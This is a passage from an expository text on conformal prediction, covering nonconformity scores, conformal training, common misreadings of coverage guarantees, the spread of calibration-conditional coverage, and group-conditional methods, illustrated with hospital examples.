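The large gap between APS and RAPS does not appear in every study. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports average set sizes of 1.60 labels for APS and 1.77 for RAPS on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 at 90% coverage. The 2020 figures for a network of that design were 12.3 and 2.57. The difference probably comes from details like the trained weights or the rescaling of the probabilities, so I would not treat a factor of five as a property of the scores. In the 2026 paper, the averages at 99% coverage were 39.1 labels for APS and 37.0 for RAPS. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, APS averaged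 6.9 labels at 95% coverage and RAPS averaged 8.2.

Boman's benchmark averages set size over a range of error levels, from 0.1% up to the model's own error rate. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, APS averaged 15.5 labels and RAPS 9.9. A score similar to one minus the probability, which divides the label's probability by the length of the whole probability vector, averaged 8.5. On CIFAR-100, the best score measured how far the network's internal representation of an image was from the average for the candidate class, without using the probabilities. Its sets averaged 2.8 labels, against 4.9 for RAPS. Boman tried only one penalty setting for RAPS, so a tuned version might do better.

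The winning score also has a small flaw. Boman tries to keep the scores exchangeable by computing the class averages from the calibration images and leaving out the image being scored. The scores still aren't exactly exchangeable, because a new image is scored with averages over all $n$ calibration images, while each calibration image is scored with averages over the other $n-1$. The same mismatch is why the ordinary jackknife has no distribution-free coverage guarantee. With 10,000 calibration images the effect is probably negligible, and computing the averages from the training images would avoid it.

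Akhavan Attar and colleagues keep the existing scores but adjust them for each input. A neural network computes a raw number for every class, called a logit, then rescales the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The rescaling discards their overall level. In one pair of CIFAR-100 images, the network gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for the first image and 0.998 for the second. That class was correct for the first, but the true class of the second ranked 27th. The negative free energy, a summary of the logits defined as $\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, where $f_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$, was 32.5 for the first image and 14.1 for the second. They multiply the score by a smooth function of this quantity, which amounts to a stricter threshold for familiar inputs and a looser one for unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet, the adjustment made almost no difference at 90% coverage, but at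 99% it reduced the average APS set from 39.1 labels to 32.9.

All of these scores assume a fixed list of labels. Free text has no such list, so methods for language models score individual claims instead, which a later section covers.

### Scores for numerical answers

The simplest score for a numerical answer is the absolute residual, $|y - \hat f(x)|$, the distance between the candidate and the model's prediction. It gives every case an interval of the same width. Suppose half the hospital's patients are routine cases, whose stays differ from the prediction by up to one day either way, and half are complicated cases, whose stays differ by up to four days. Within each group, all errors in the range are equally likely. With a large calibration set and an error level of 0.1, the threshold is 3.2 days, so the intervals contain the true stay for every routine patient but for only 80% of the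 complicated ones.

The scaled residual, $|y - \hat f(x)| / \hat\sigma(x)$, divides the absolute error by an estimate of how spread out the answers are for that input. If the estimates are 1 for routine patients and 4 for complicated ones, the threshold is 0.9. The intervals become the prediction plus or minus 0.9 days for routine patients and 3.6 days for complicated ones. Both groups now have 90% coverage, and the average width falls from 6.4 days to 4.5.

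Scaled intervals are still symmetric, while hospital stays are usually lopsided, since a patient expected to stay ten days might stay thirty but can't stay minus ten. Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès addressed this in 2019 with conformalized quantile regression. It starts from a model that estimates a low and a high quantile for each input, $\hat\tau_{\text{lo}}(x)$ and $\hat\tau_{\text{hi}}(x)$, for example the 5% and 95% points. The score is the signed distance from the interval between them:

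$$s(x,y) = \max\{\hat\tau_{\text{lo}}(x) - y,\ \ y - \hat\tau_{\text{hi}}(x)\}.$$

If the estimated interval is 8 to 21 days, a stay of 23 days scores 2 and a stay of 10 days scores −2. A threshold of 1.5 widens the interval to between 6.5 and 22.5 days, and a negative threshold would shrink it. The correction is the same number of days for every patient, so differences in width between patients come entirely from the quantile model. Calibration won't correct that model if it is badly wrong for one kind of patient.

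A prediction set can consist of more than one interval. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues uses two models and takes the smaller of their residuals as the score. When the models' predictions are far enough apart, the set consists of two separate intervals. This would suit predicting the length of hospital stays after an operation where patients either go home quickly or develop complications and stay for weeks.

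### Training a model for small sets

A classifier normally learns to give the true label a high probability, and nothing in its training refers to the prediction sets it will later produce. Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, proposed conformal training, which includes set size in the training objective. Networks learn from small batches of examples, and the method runs a simulated calibration within each one:

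1. Split the batch in half at random.
2. Compute a threshold $\hat q$ from the scores in the first half.
3. Form prediction sets for the second half.
4. Adjust the model to make those sets smaller.

The last step needs gradients, which measure how a slight change in the model would change the result. The size of a set is a whole number, so a slight change usually leaves it the same and the gradient is zero. Stutz and colleagues therefore replace membership with a degree of membership, $1/(1 + e^{(s - \hat q)/T})$. At $T = 0.1$, a label whose score is 0.05 below the threshold counts as 0.62 of a member, and one 0.3 above it counts as 0.05. They also make the threshold differentiable by using a smooth approximation to sorting. The penalty is the sum of the memberships minus one, or zero if that is negative, so sets with a single label incur no penalty. An optional extra term rewards including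 the true label.

At 99% coverage and with that extra term, conformal training reduced the average APS set on CIFAR-100 from 16.6 labels to 12.7. With one minus the probability as the final score, it reduced the average only from 10.6 to 10.4. On this dataset, changing the score therefore shrank the sets more than retraining for APS did. With the simpler score, conformal training reduced set size more on other datasets, for example by 18.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the gains on CIFAR were small because they trained only a final linear layer on top of an existing network.

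Networks trained from scratch in this way produced smaller prediction sets, but their single best guess could be 2 to 6% less accurate. Training also failed to converge on handwritten digits with batches of 100 and an error level of 0.01. Each batch left 50 examples for calibration, about half the minimum that ordinary conformal prediction needs at that error level.

The method can also influence which labels appear together. On CIFAR-100, 40% of the prediction sets for images of human-made things also contained a natural class. Penalizing that combination cut the share to 16%, but the average set grew to 16.5 labels. Stutz and colleagues have medical uses in mind, since a doctor may not want a frightening diagnosis in the prediction set for a patient with a minor complaint.

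This training doesn't provide a guarantee by itself. The thresholds come from smooth approximations, and the model keeps changing after each one is computed. More importantly, the model has learned from all the examples in the batches, so those examples can't serve as its calibration set. Stutz and colleagues therefore discard the training thresholds and calibrate the finished model on fresh data with ordinary sorting. The usual proof then applies, regardless of how well the training went.

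Later work has focused on the training objective. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025) argues that smooth membership is least accurate near the threshold, where labels are included or excluded, so training may reduce the approximate set size without reducing the real one. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) combines the ordinary classification loss with a penalty on sets larger than a chosen target size. In either case, a poor approximation wastes training effort but can't damage coverage, as long as calibration on fresh data follows.

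### Cotton's information gap

The hospital's fixed-width intervals were too wide for routine patients and too narrow for complicated ones. Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, puts a number on what such a method loses when somebody reads its output as a full forecast. Let $R = Y - \hat f(X)$ be the signed residual. A method that pools residuals gives every case the same error distribution, with density $\bar r$, centred on the prediction. An ideal forecaster would use the density $r(\cdot \mid x)$ that holds for the particular input. Cotton compares them by the logarithm of the density that each assigned to what happened, a standard way to score forecasts, and proves that

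$$\mathbb{E}[\log r(R \mid X)] - \mathbb{E}[\log \bar r(R)] = I(R; X).$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the residual and the input, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the residual. It is zero only if the residual has the same distribution for every input.

The proof takes a few lines. If a forecaster uses any single error density $h$ for everyone, its average loss against the ideal is

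$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{r(R \mid X)}{h(R)}\right] = I(R;X) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar r \,\|\, h),$$

where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and vanishes when $h = \bar r$. Pooling is therefore the best that a method can do while ignoring the input, but more calibration data will never remove the first term.

The gap is 0.38 for the hospital's two groups. In betting terms, which Cotton also uses, someone who knew each patient's group and bet against odds set from the pooled residuals would grow their wealth by about 46% per round in the long run. Predicting the average stay more accurately wouldn't reduce the gap, because the predictions in the example are already right on average and only the spread differs between the groups.

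Cotton accepts that a score that depends on the input is a valid reply to his argument. He names the scaled residual as the simplest such score and says that his result doesn't apply to conformalized quantile regression or conformal training. Repeating his calculation with scaled residuals changes the gap to $I(R/\hat\sigma(X); X)$. This is zero in the hospital example, because after scaling both groups have errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. But with a poor estimate of the spread, the new gap could be larger than the old one.

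Cotton's closing claim that the split conformal guarantee entails a loss of exactly $I(R;X)$ is therefore too strong. The scaled score has the same guarantee and loses nothing in the hospital example. Earlier in the paper, he more accurately attributes the loss to using a single error shape rather than to calibration. He also claims that the vast majority of applications pool residuals, but gives no count. Cotton considers the method often ideal when a user wants a set with known coverage, such as a shortlist, rather than a full forecast.

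## What a coverage statement does and does not say

A better score makes prediction sets smaller, but the guarantee is still marginal coverage, $\mathbb{P}\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\} \ge 1 - \alpha$. This probability is an average over the calibration examples, the new input and its true answer. To check it at an error level of 0.1, a hospital would draw 99 calibration patients, compute a threshold, draw one new patient and note whether the prediction set contains the right disease. It would then repeat the procedure many times, with new patients and a new threshold each time. In the long run, at least 90% of the prediction sets would contain the right disease.

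A 90% coverage guarantee is an average over both calibration sets and patients. A hospital, however, calibrates once and keeps the same threshold for all later patients. Most misreadings of the guarantee apply the 90% to something narrower than the full average, such as one patient's prediction set or the one calibration set in use.

### Common misreadings

Suppose the calibration set is so large that the luck of the draw plays no part, and 1,000 patients get these lists:

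| Diseases on the list | Patients | Lists with the right disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| 2 | 300 | 290 | 97% |
| 3 or more | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| All lists | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A doctor who holds a particular list can't conclude that it has a 90% chance of being right, because the odds vary with the list's length. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, finds this mistake in a *Nature Medicine* commentary that credits the method with "personalized measures of uncertainty". The method adapts the list to the patient's symptoms, but not the 90%. Hullman also finds papers that say the score measures how unusual the patient is, when it measures how badly a candidate disease fits. A patient unlike any in the training data can therefore still get a short list if the program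 is confident.

In the table, lists with a single disease include the correct disease only 85% of the time. An overconfident program produces this pattern when it gives its first guess a probability of 0.95 for all 600 patients and is wrong about 90 of them. A commenter on Hullman's earlier post, *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, warns that readers will tend to assume single-disease lists are more reliable, because the doubtful cases seem to have gone into the longer lists.

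The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to each group of patients separately. A group that makes up a tenth of all patients can have no coverage. For example, if the lists are right for all 900 adults and wrong for all 100 children, overall coverage is still 90%. No distribution-free method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input, but some variants can guarantee it for chosen groups or classes. Hullman therefore also considers sceptics mistaken when they reject every conformal method because the simplest one guarantees only average coverage.

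The coverage guarantee may not hold at all among cases chosen after seeing the output. Suppose a drug company computes 90% intervals for the effects of 1,000 compounds, none of which has any effect. Fifty intervals lie entirely above zero, 50 lie entirely below, and the other 900 contain zero, so coverage is exactly 90%. If the company pursues only the 50 compounds with intervals above zero, all 50 of those intervals are wrong. Certifying an error rate for the selected cases requires a different procedure, which the section on abstention describes.

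The "true answer" in the formula is the label in the records, which may be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a wrong diagnosis on file, and 900 of the 1,000 lists contain the recorded disease. In the worst case, those 900 include the lists of all 100 patients with wrong records, and none of these 100 lists also contains the real disease. Only 800 lists would then contain the patient's real disease. A program trained on records with the same systematic mistakes would tend towards this worst case, because it learns to repeat them.

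### Variation between calibration sets

Misses are correlated among lists that share a threshold. If 1,000 patients' lists missed independently with probability 10%, the number of misses would have a standard deviation of about 9.5. When the lists share a threshold computed from a single calibration set of 99 patients, it is about 31. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives this dependence by counting ranks. After $m$ new patients and $j$ misses, the next list misses with probability $(10+j)/(100+m)$. If the first ten lists all miss, this probability rises from 10% to 18%, because the misses are evidence that the threshold is too low.

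The hospital can avoid this dependence by adding each new patient to the calibration set once the diagnosis is known, and recomputing the threshold. Barring ties, the rank of each new score among all the scores so far is independent of the earlier ranks, so the errors are independent too. Successive predictions are right at the promised rate even though they rely on one accumulating dataset, which Shafer and Vovk regard as the most novel and valuable feature of conformal prediction. This method only works if the true answers become known, and in most applications users calibrate once.

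For a fixed calibration set, the relevant quantity is calibration-conditional coverage, the share of all future patients whose true disease scores at or below the threshold. Its distribution is known exactly. Replace every score by the share of future patients who would score no higher. If the examples are independent draws and the scores have no ties, the calibration scores become $n$ independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data. Coverage is then the $k$-th smallest of these numbers, and so it follows a Beta distribution:

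$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}}.$$

Marques proves the same result for infinite exchangeable sequences. At an error level of 0.1 it gives these figures:

| $n$ | Distribution | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Beta(9, 1) | 9.0 points | 39% | 23% |
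| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 3.0 points | 46% | 6% |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.9 points | 49% | practically none |

More calibration data makes the shortfall smaller when coverage falls below 90%, but it does not make a shortfall less likely, because the distribution of coverage stays centred near 90%.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the usual guarantee presumes frequent recalibration on fresh data, which they consider infeasible in clinics. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types, then calibrated it many times on separate small sets. With ten images per set, average coverage was above 90%, but 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the theoretical figure of $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. They report that the shortfall disappeared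 with 200 images per set, though in theory it still has a probability of between 1% and 2%. They worry that the phrase "valid for any sample size", though true of average coverage, can lead a clinician to think that ten calibration cases are as good as a thousand.

### A stricter threshold

A user who calibrates only once can ask for more: coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. The formula for this comes from a simple count. Coverage falls below 90% exactly when the threshold lies below the point that separates the top 10% of future scores from the rest. This happens when at most $n-k$ of the calibration scores come from that top 10%. The number that do is binomial, so the user takes the smallest $k$ for which

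$$\mathbb{P}\{\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le n-k\} \le \delta.$$

$k$ is 95 instead of 90 when $n = 99$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and the chance of coverage below 90% drops from 46% to 2.5%. This is the same as running the ordinary method at an error level of 0.05, so average coverage rises to 95% and the lists get longer. With 999 examples, $k$ is 915 and average coverage is only 91.5%. The minimum calibration set is also larger, because even the largest score is a safe threshold only if $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$. That requires at least 29 examples here, compared with nine for the ordinary guarantee.

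Kladny and colleagues present an equivalent guarantee, due to Vovk, but consider it informative only for very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic, because a hospital with 99 labelled cases can get this guarantee by halving its error level, although how much longer its lists become depends on the program.

Ensuring that coverage is neither much above nor much below 90% takes far more data. Marques calculates that staying within five points of 90% with probability 95% takes 128 calibration examples. Staying within one point takes 3,448, and staying within half a point takes 13,821. The spread in coverage shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples, so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number needed.

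More recent work addresses coverage for a single calibration set. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new arguments that split conformal methods come near the desired coverage with high probability over the calibration draw. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) focuses on engineering, where a fast learned model replaces a slow simulation. A designer may want separate error bounds for each part of an aircraft but have only a few simulated cases for some parts. The paper's method replaces the guarantee about average coverage with a probability statement about the coverage of the predictor in use. It converges to the standard method for large calibration sets.

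### The dispute over usefulness

In early 2024 Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned in a series of blog posts whether such guarantees are worth having. Hullman set out his objections and answered them. One objection is that decision-makers want coverage for the individual case but get an average instead. Recht also thinks that researchers care too much about guarantees and too little about whether the sets are useful. Two data points are enough for a "95%" guarantee, but with so few, the set has to contain every possible answer. He adds that acting on predictions often changes the data, which breaks exchangeability.

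His most distinctive objection is that with several chances to correct a decision later (recourse), "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct", and single predictions are enough for nearly optimal decisions.

Hullman accepts the limitations but not the conclusion. She imagines a doctor diagnosing a skin condition with the help of a neural network. The network may be more accurate on test images, but the doctor has information about the patient that the network lacks. Seeing several candidate conditions might remind a hurried doctor of one they had overlooked, or it might distract them. Whether it helps depends on the decision and on what the doctor would have seen otherwise, so Hullman thinks experiments are needed.

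The argument from recourse is convincing for minor, reversible decisions, but much less so for surgery. One commenter on the post observed that after a wrong diagnosis the remaining options are usually worse than the original ones. Andrew Gelman, whose blog carried the exchange, gave an example in which a single prediction leaves out essential information. If a model forecasts 49% of the vote for a candidate, with a standard deviation of 3 points, it would be terrible to report only that the candidate will lose. With normally distributed errors, the candidate would win more than a third of the time.

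Cherian, in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, concedes part of Recht's case. With 100 calibration examples, the $n+1$ correction in the threshold raises average coverage by only one point, from 89.1% to 90.1%, while random variation in the calibration sample moves coverage by about three points. As $n$ grows, the correction shrinks like $1/n$ and the variation shrinks more slowly, like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The finite-sample guarantee therefore matters most for very small error levels and small calibration sets. Cherian sees the real value of the split method in the choice of score and in holding data back. This is a fair account of the everyday case, but it gives up some of the method's appeal, since anyone who holds back data and sorts the errors gets nearly the same intervals without the correction.

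### Conformal sets and Bayesian beliefs

Bayesian statistics offers the kind of statement that Recht's decision-maker wants. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, put the two side by side. The conformal probability averages over both the past data and the new case, and it holds for every distribution. A Bayesian one treats the past data as given:

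$$\mathbb{P}\{Y_{n+1} \in C \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_n\} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where the probability comes from a model and a prior distribution over its parameters. This applies to the data in hand, but if the model is wrong, the sets may contain the truth much less often than stated. Deliu and Liseo suggest combining the methods by using the Bayesian predictive density to score candidates. The prior can then make the intervals shorter, and the conformal step protects coverage if the prior is bad.

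Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* that a conformal set is a certificate and should not be treated as a belief. One of their theorems shows that the threshold depends on the mix of cases whenever the distribution of scores varies with the input. In the earlier example of hospital stays, with equal numbers of routine and complicated patients, the threshold was 3.2 days. If 90% of the patients are routine, it falls to 0.97 days. A complicated patient's interval is then less than a third as wide and contains the true stay only 24% of the time, although nothing about complicated patients has changed. A belief about this patient shouldn't depend on who else is in the hospital. The scaled residual would avoid this problem, since it would give the same threshold for both mixes of patients.

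Datta and colleagues also study updating. With no inputs, the rank argument gives a new observation a $1/(n+1)$ chance of falling in each of the gaps between and beyond the $n$ past ones. They show that no ordinary joint distribution of an exchangeable sequence has these as its conditional probabilities. Someone who used them as betting odds, updating after each observation, would be open to an infinite collection of bets that together guarantee a loss. Nobody places infinitely many bets, so this result matters less in practice than the advice to use conformal prediction as a final check on an output and a full probability model for any earlier steps that update or reuse the uncertainty.

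Jake Snell and Thomas Griffiths take a more conciliatory view in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025). They start from the same gaps between calibration scores. The share of future cases that falls into each gap is random, and with 99 calibration scores the first 90 shares add up to the Beta(90, 10) variable from the table. Snell and Griffiths interpret this distribution as uncertainty about the expected loss after calibration. They recommend reporting the whole distribution, whereas standard conformal methods control only the mean. Fisher took a similar step with his "fiducial" probabilities, and Datta and colleagues place conformal prediction in that tradition.

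A prediction set can also be the right basis for a decision without being a belief. The textbook rule, described in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026), is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss given the input, but this requires a conditional distribution that nobody knows. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues prove that prediction sets are optimal for people who want to maximise their value at risk, meaning the best outcome they can count on with, say, 90% probability. For example, a doctor who picks the treatment whose worst result over the listed diseases is least bad will do at least as well as that worst result whenever the list includes the patient's disease.

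This criterion doesn't account for how bad the errors in the remaining 10% of cases can be. A commenter on Hullman's follow-up post describes a chatbot whose user probably has heartburn but might be having a heart attack. The best advice may be to go to hospital, even if a heart attack is too unlikely to make the list.

### Experiments with human decision-makers

Hullman's lab tested prediction sets on people in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Participants labelled photographs under one of four conditions: no help, the model's top guess with its probability, its top ten guesses with their probabilities, or a conformal set with 95% coverage. The researchers altered some photographs so that they no longer resembled the model's training data.

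Hullman reports that on the familiar photographs, the sets offered little advantage over the other two displays and lowered accuracy for some types of image. They averaged about 11 labels for easy images and 30 for hard ones. On the altered photographs, people were slightly more accurate with the sets, even though the sets averaged 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. The sets still contained the right label for 95% of the altered photographs in the test, compared with 83% for the top ten guesses and 70% for the top guess. The benefit may therefore have come from showing people the right answer more often, which a longer fixed list might also have done.

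A pre-registered randomised trial, summarised in a comment on Hullman's first post, removed this difference by comparing conformal sets with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. People were significantly more accurate with the conformal sets, which suggests that varying the size of the set with the difficulty of the case helps. The two results are compatible, because Hullman's participants could also see the model's confidence from the probabilities beside the top guesses.

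## Coverage for individual cases and subgroups

Marginal coverage can hold even when coverage is much lower for a small group. If a tenth of a hospital's patients are children, and the lists contain the right disease for 95% of adults but only 45% of children, overall coverage is still 90%. This can happen when most calibration patients are adults, because the threshold then mainly reflects how well the program does on adults.

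The obvious remedy is to demand 90% coverage for each patient, given everything the program knows about that patient. This is test-conditional coverage:

$$\mathbb{P}\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\} \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every input } x.$$

The probability still averages over calibration sets, but no longer over patients. This requirement is easy to meet if the input has only a few possible values. For example, a program that knew only which of four wards a patient was in could use a separate threshold for each ward. The requirement is hard to meet for continuous inputs, because no exact value has positive probability and no two patients have the same record.

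### Why no method can cover every input

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that, for continuous inputs and numerical answers, a distribution-free method with test-conditional coverage must give sets of infinite expected length at almost every input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) starts from this result.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Let $P$ be the real distribution of patients, let $x$ be any patient record that has probability zero under $P$, and let $y$ be any answer, however absurd, such as a hospital stay of 10,000 days. Let $P'$ be the distribution that produces $x$ with the answer $y$ with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise draws from $P$. Under $P'$, every patient with record $x$ therefore stays 10,000 days. The method must work for $P'$ too, so its interval at $x$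 must contain 10,000 days with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

However, $n$ draws from $P'$ include none of the planted patients with probability at least $1 - n\varepsilon$, and they then look just like draws from $P$. So with data from the real distribution,

$$\mathbb{P}_P\{y \in C(x)\} \ge 1 - \alpha - n\varepsilon.$$

This holds for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$, so the probability is at least $1-\alpha$. The same argument works for every other answer. At an error level of 0.1, the interval therefore contains each possible number at least 90% of the time, so its expected length is infinite.

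The theorem rules out a method that gives short intervals when the data are well behaved and long ones only when they are not, because the bound holds for every distribution with continuous inputs, including the smoothest. No finite sample can show that there are no spikes between the observed records, so a method that must allow for spikes has to allow for them everywhere.

A method that ignores the data and returns every possible answer with probability $1-\alpha$, and the empty set otherwise, already does as well as the theorem permits. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* derives the result from a 1955 theorem about the power of statistical tests, and also covers finite lists of answers. In that case, the set must contain, on average, at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of all the answers. With nine diseases and an error level of 0.1, that is an average of at least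 8.1 diseases, and a random score would do as well.

Assumptions about the distribution make test-conditional coverage possible. The textbook interval for linear regression has it if the average answer is linear in the inputs and the errors are normal with the same variance everywhere. If the distribution is only assumed to be smooth, some methods approach test-conditional coverage as the sample grows. In both cases the user gives up the distribution-free guarantee. At an error level of 0.1, a separate threshold for each record would need nine calibration patients with exactly that record, so it doesn't help much that computers store finitely many digits and two records could in principle be identical.

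### Coverage in every large region

Barber and colleagues considered the weaker requirement that coverage be at least $1-\alpha$ in every region of inputs with probability at least $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, this would guarantee coverage for the children in the opening example and for any other group that makes up a tenth of the patients, without anyone having to name the groups in advance.

A crude way to achieve this is to run ordinary conformal prediction at error level $\alpha\delta$. If $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the overall coverage is 99%, so at most 1% of all prediction sets miss. Even if every miss falls on the same tenth of the patients, the error rate in that group is at most 10%. However, every patient then gets a 99% set, including those for whom the ordinary threshold was already adequate.

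Unfortunately, there is almost nothing better. Let $L_P(1-t)$ be the shortest average length of intervals with coverage $1-t$ that somebody who knew the distribution $P$ could construct. Barber and colleagues prove that any distribution-free method meeting the weaker target has, for continuous inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] \ \ge\ \inf_{0 \le c \le 1} \ \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\, L_P(1 - c\alpha\delta).$$

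The crude method corresponds to $c = 1$. Smaller values of $c$ give a variant with even longer intervals that sometimes returns the empty set instead. If the errors are normal and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are 0.1, the average length is smallest at $c = 1$, so no method can have shorter intervals on average than the ideal 99% intervals, which are 57% longer than the ideal 90% intervals.

The target is so demanding because "every region" includes regions that nobody could describe beforehand. In a large but finite population where no two patients have the same record, one such region consists of the records of the tenth of patients whose stays turn out to be furthest from the prediction. The intervals must contain 90% of these patients' stays, so at most 1% of all patients can be both in this tenth and missed. The proof makes this precise by replacing $P$ with a very long list of draws from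 it. A sample of $n+1$ from the list is almost indistinguishable from a sample from $P$ if the list is much longer than $n^2$.

A useful guarantee therefore has to restrict the regions it applies to. One natural choice is balls, each containing all patients within some distance of a given record. Barber and colleagues describe a method that works for any choice of permitted regions. For each new patient, it computes a threshold within every permitted region that contains the patient and has enough calibration cases, then uses the largest threshold. The guarantee then holds for all the permitted regions, though the method may be very slow to compute.

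How much the intervals grow depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For balls in $d$ dimensions, it is $d+1$. If the VC dimension is small compared with $\delta n/\log n$, the method's intervals are nearly as short as if the user knew the right threshold for every region. Once it reaches $2n+2$, where $n$ now counts all past examples, the restriction brings no improvement for methods that must work on all exchangeable data. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so with 50,000 past photographs even balls exceed this limit. A user would have to measure similarity with far fewer features.

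### A threshold for each group or label

If the hospital is worried about children, it can compute one threshold from the children in the calibration set and another from the adults, using the usual formula with each group's own count in place of $n$. Vovk and his colleagues named this approach Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter of coloured rectangles. Patients within a group are exchangeable, so the rank argument applies to each group. The groups must not overlap, and the hospital has to define them without looking at the calibration data.

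Separate thresholds don't necessarily make the sets larger. In the earlier hospital-stay example, separate thresholds for routine and complicated patients would give the same intervals as the scaled residual if the calibration groups were large. Those intervals were shorter on average than the pooled ones. The scaled residual required an estimate of the spread for each patient, whereas Mondrian prediction requires only the patient's group.

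Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more calibration data. At an error level of 0.1, a group needs at least nine calibration cases, or its patients get prediction sets that contain every possible answer. A group with 9 to 18 cases gets its largest score as the threshold, so its average coverage is up to 95% and its sets are larger than necessary. Coverage is also less predictable in small groups. If 50 of 500 calibration patients are children, the standard deviation of the children's coverage across calibration sets is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for overall coverage with one pooled threshold.

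The same idea works for labels. Ordinary coverage allows the lists to miss a rare disease every time, even one as serious as a perforated ulcer. The method can instead set a separate threshold for each disease, using only the scores of calibration patients who had that disease. At least 90% of patients who have a perforated ulcer then get a list that includes it. The doctor doesn't need to know the true disease to form the list, because the method tests each candidate against its own threshold.

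Rare labels make the lists longer. A disease with fewer than nine calibration cases stays on every patient's list, so if the program recognised 200 such diseases, every list would contain all 200. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow groups defined by the input and the label together, such as children with appendicitis, which divides the data further.

### Overlapping groups and reweightings

Patients usually belong to several groups at once. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a hospital may want coverage in 20 groups, one for each value of each attribute. To use Mondrian prediction, it would have to divide the patients into all 1,024 combinations of values and find at least nine calibration cases for each.

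A method proposed by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoids this. It starts from the fact that test-conditional coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X_{n+1})\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. One can think of $f$ as a weight on patients. The equation gives marginal coverage if $f$ is 1 for everybody, and coverage among children if $f$ is 1 for children and 0 for adults. Requiring it for every $f$ is impossible, so the user chooses a class $\mathcal{F}$ of weights and requires coverage only over that class.

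The threshold then becomes a function $g(x)$ from the same class. For children and surgical patients, it could be

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \mathbf{1}\{\text{child}\} + \beta_2 \mathbf{1}\{\text{surgery}\},$$

so that a child who has had surgery gets the sum of all three terms. The method finds the coefficients by quantile regression, which minimises the total "pinball" loss

$$\ell(g, S) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(S - g) & \text{if } S \ge g, \\ \alpha\,(g - S) & \text{if } S < g. \end{cases}$$

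At $\alpha = 0.1$, raising a threshold slightly lowers the loss by 0.9 per unit for each score above it and raises it by 0.1 per unit for each score below. These effects balance when nine times as many scores lie below the threshold as above, so the best single constant threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores. Changing $\beta_1$ moves the threshold for children only, so at its best value 90% of the children's scores are below their thresholds. Likewise, at the best value of $\beta_2$, 90% of the surgical patients' scores are below theirs.

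Ordinary quantile regression achieves this balance on the calibration patients, but the new patient played no part in the fit. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include the new patient, as in full conformal prediction:

1. Add the new input to the calibration data, with a trial answer $y$ and its score.
2. Fit $g$ to all $n+1$ scores.
3. Keep $y$ if its score is at or below the new patient's fitted threshold.

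When the trial answer is the true one, the fit treats all $n+1$ patients alike. Ignoring scores that lie exactly on the fitted threshold, the balance condition is

$$\frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} f(X_i)\big(\mathbf{1}\{S_i \le g(X_i)\} - (1-\alpha)\big) = 0 \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

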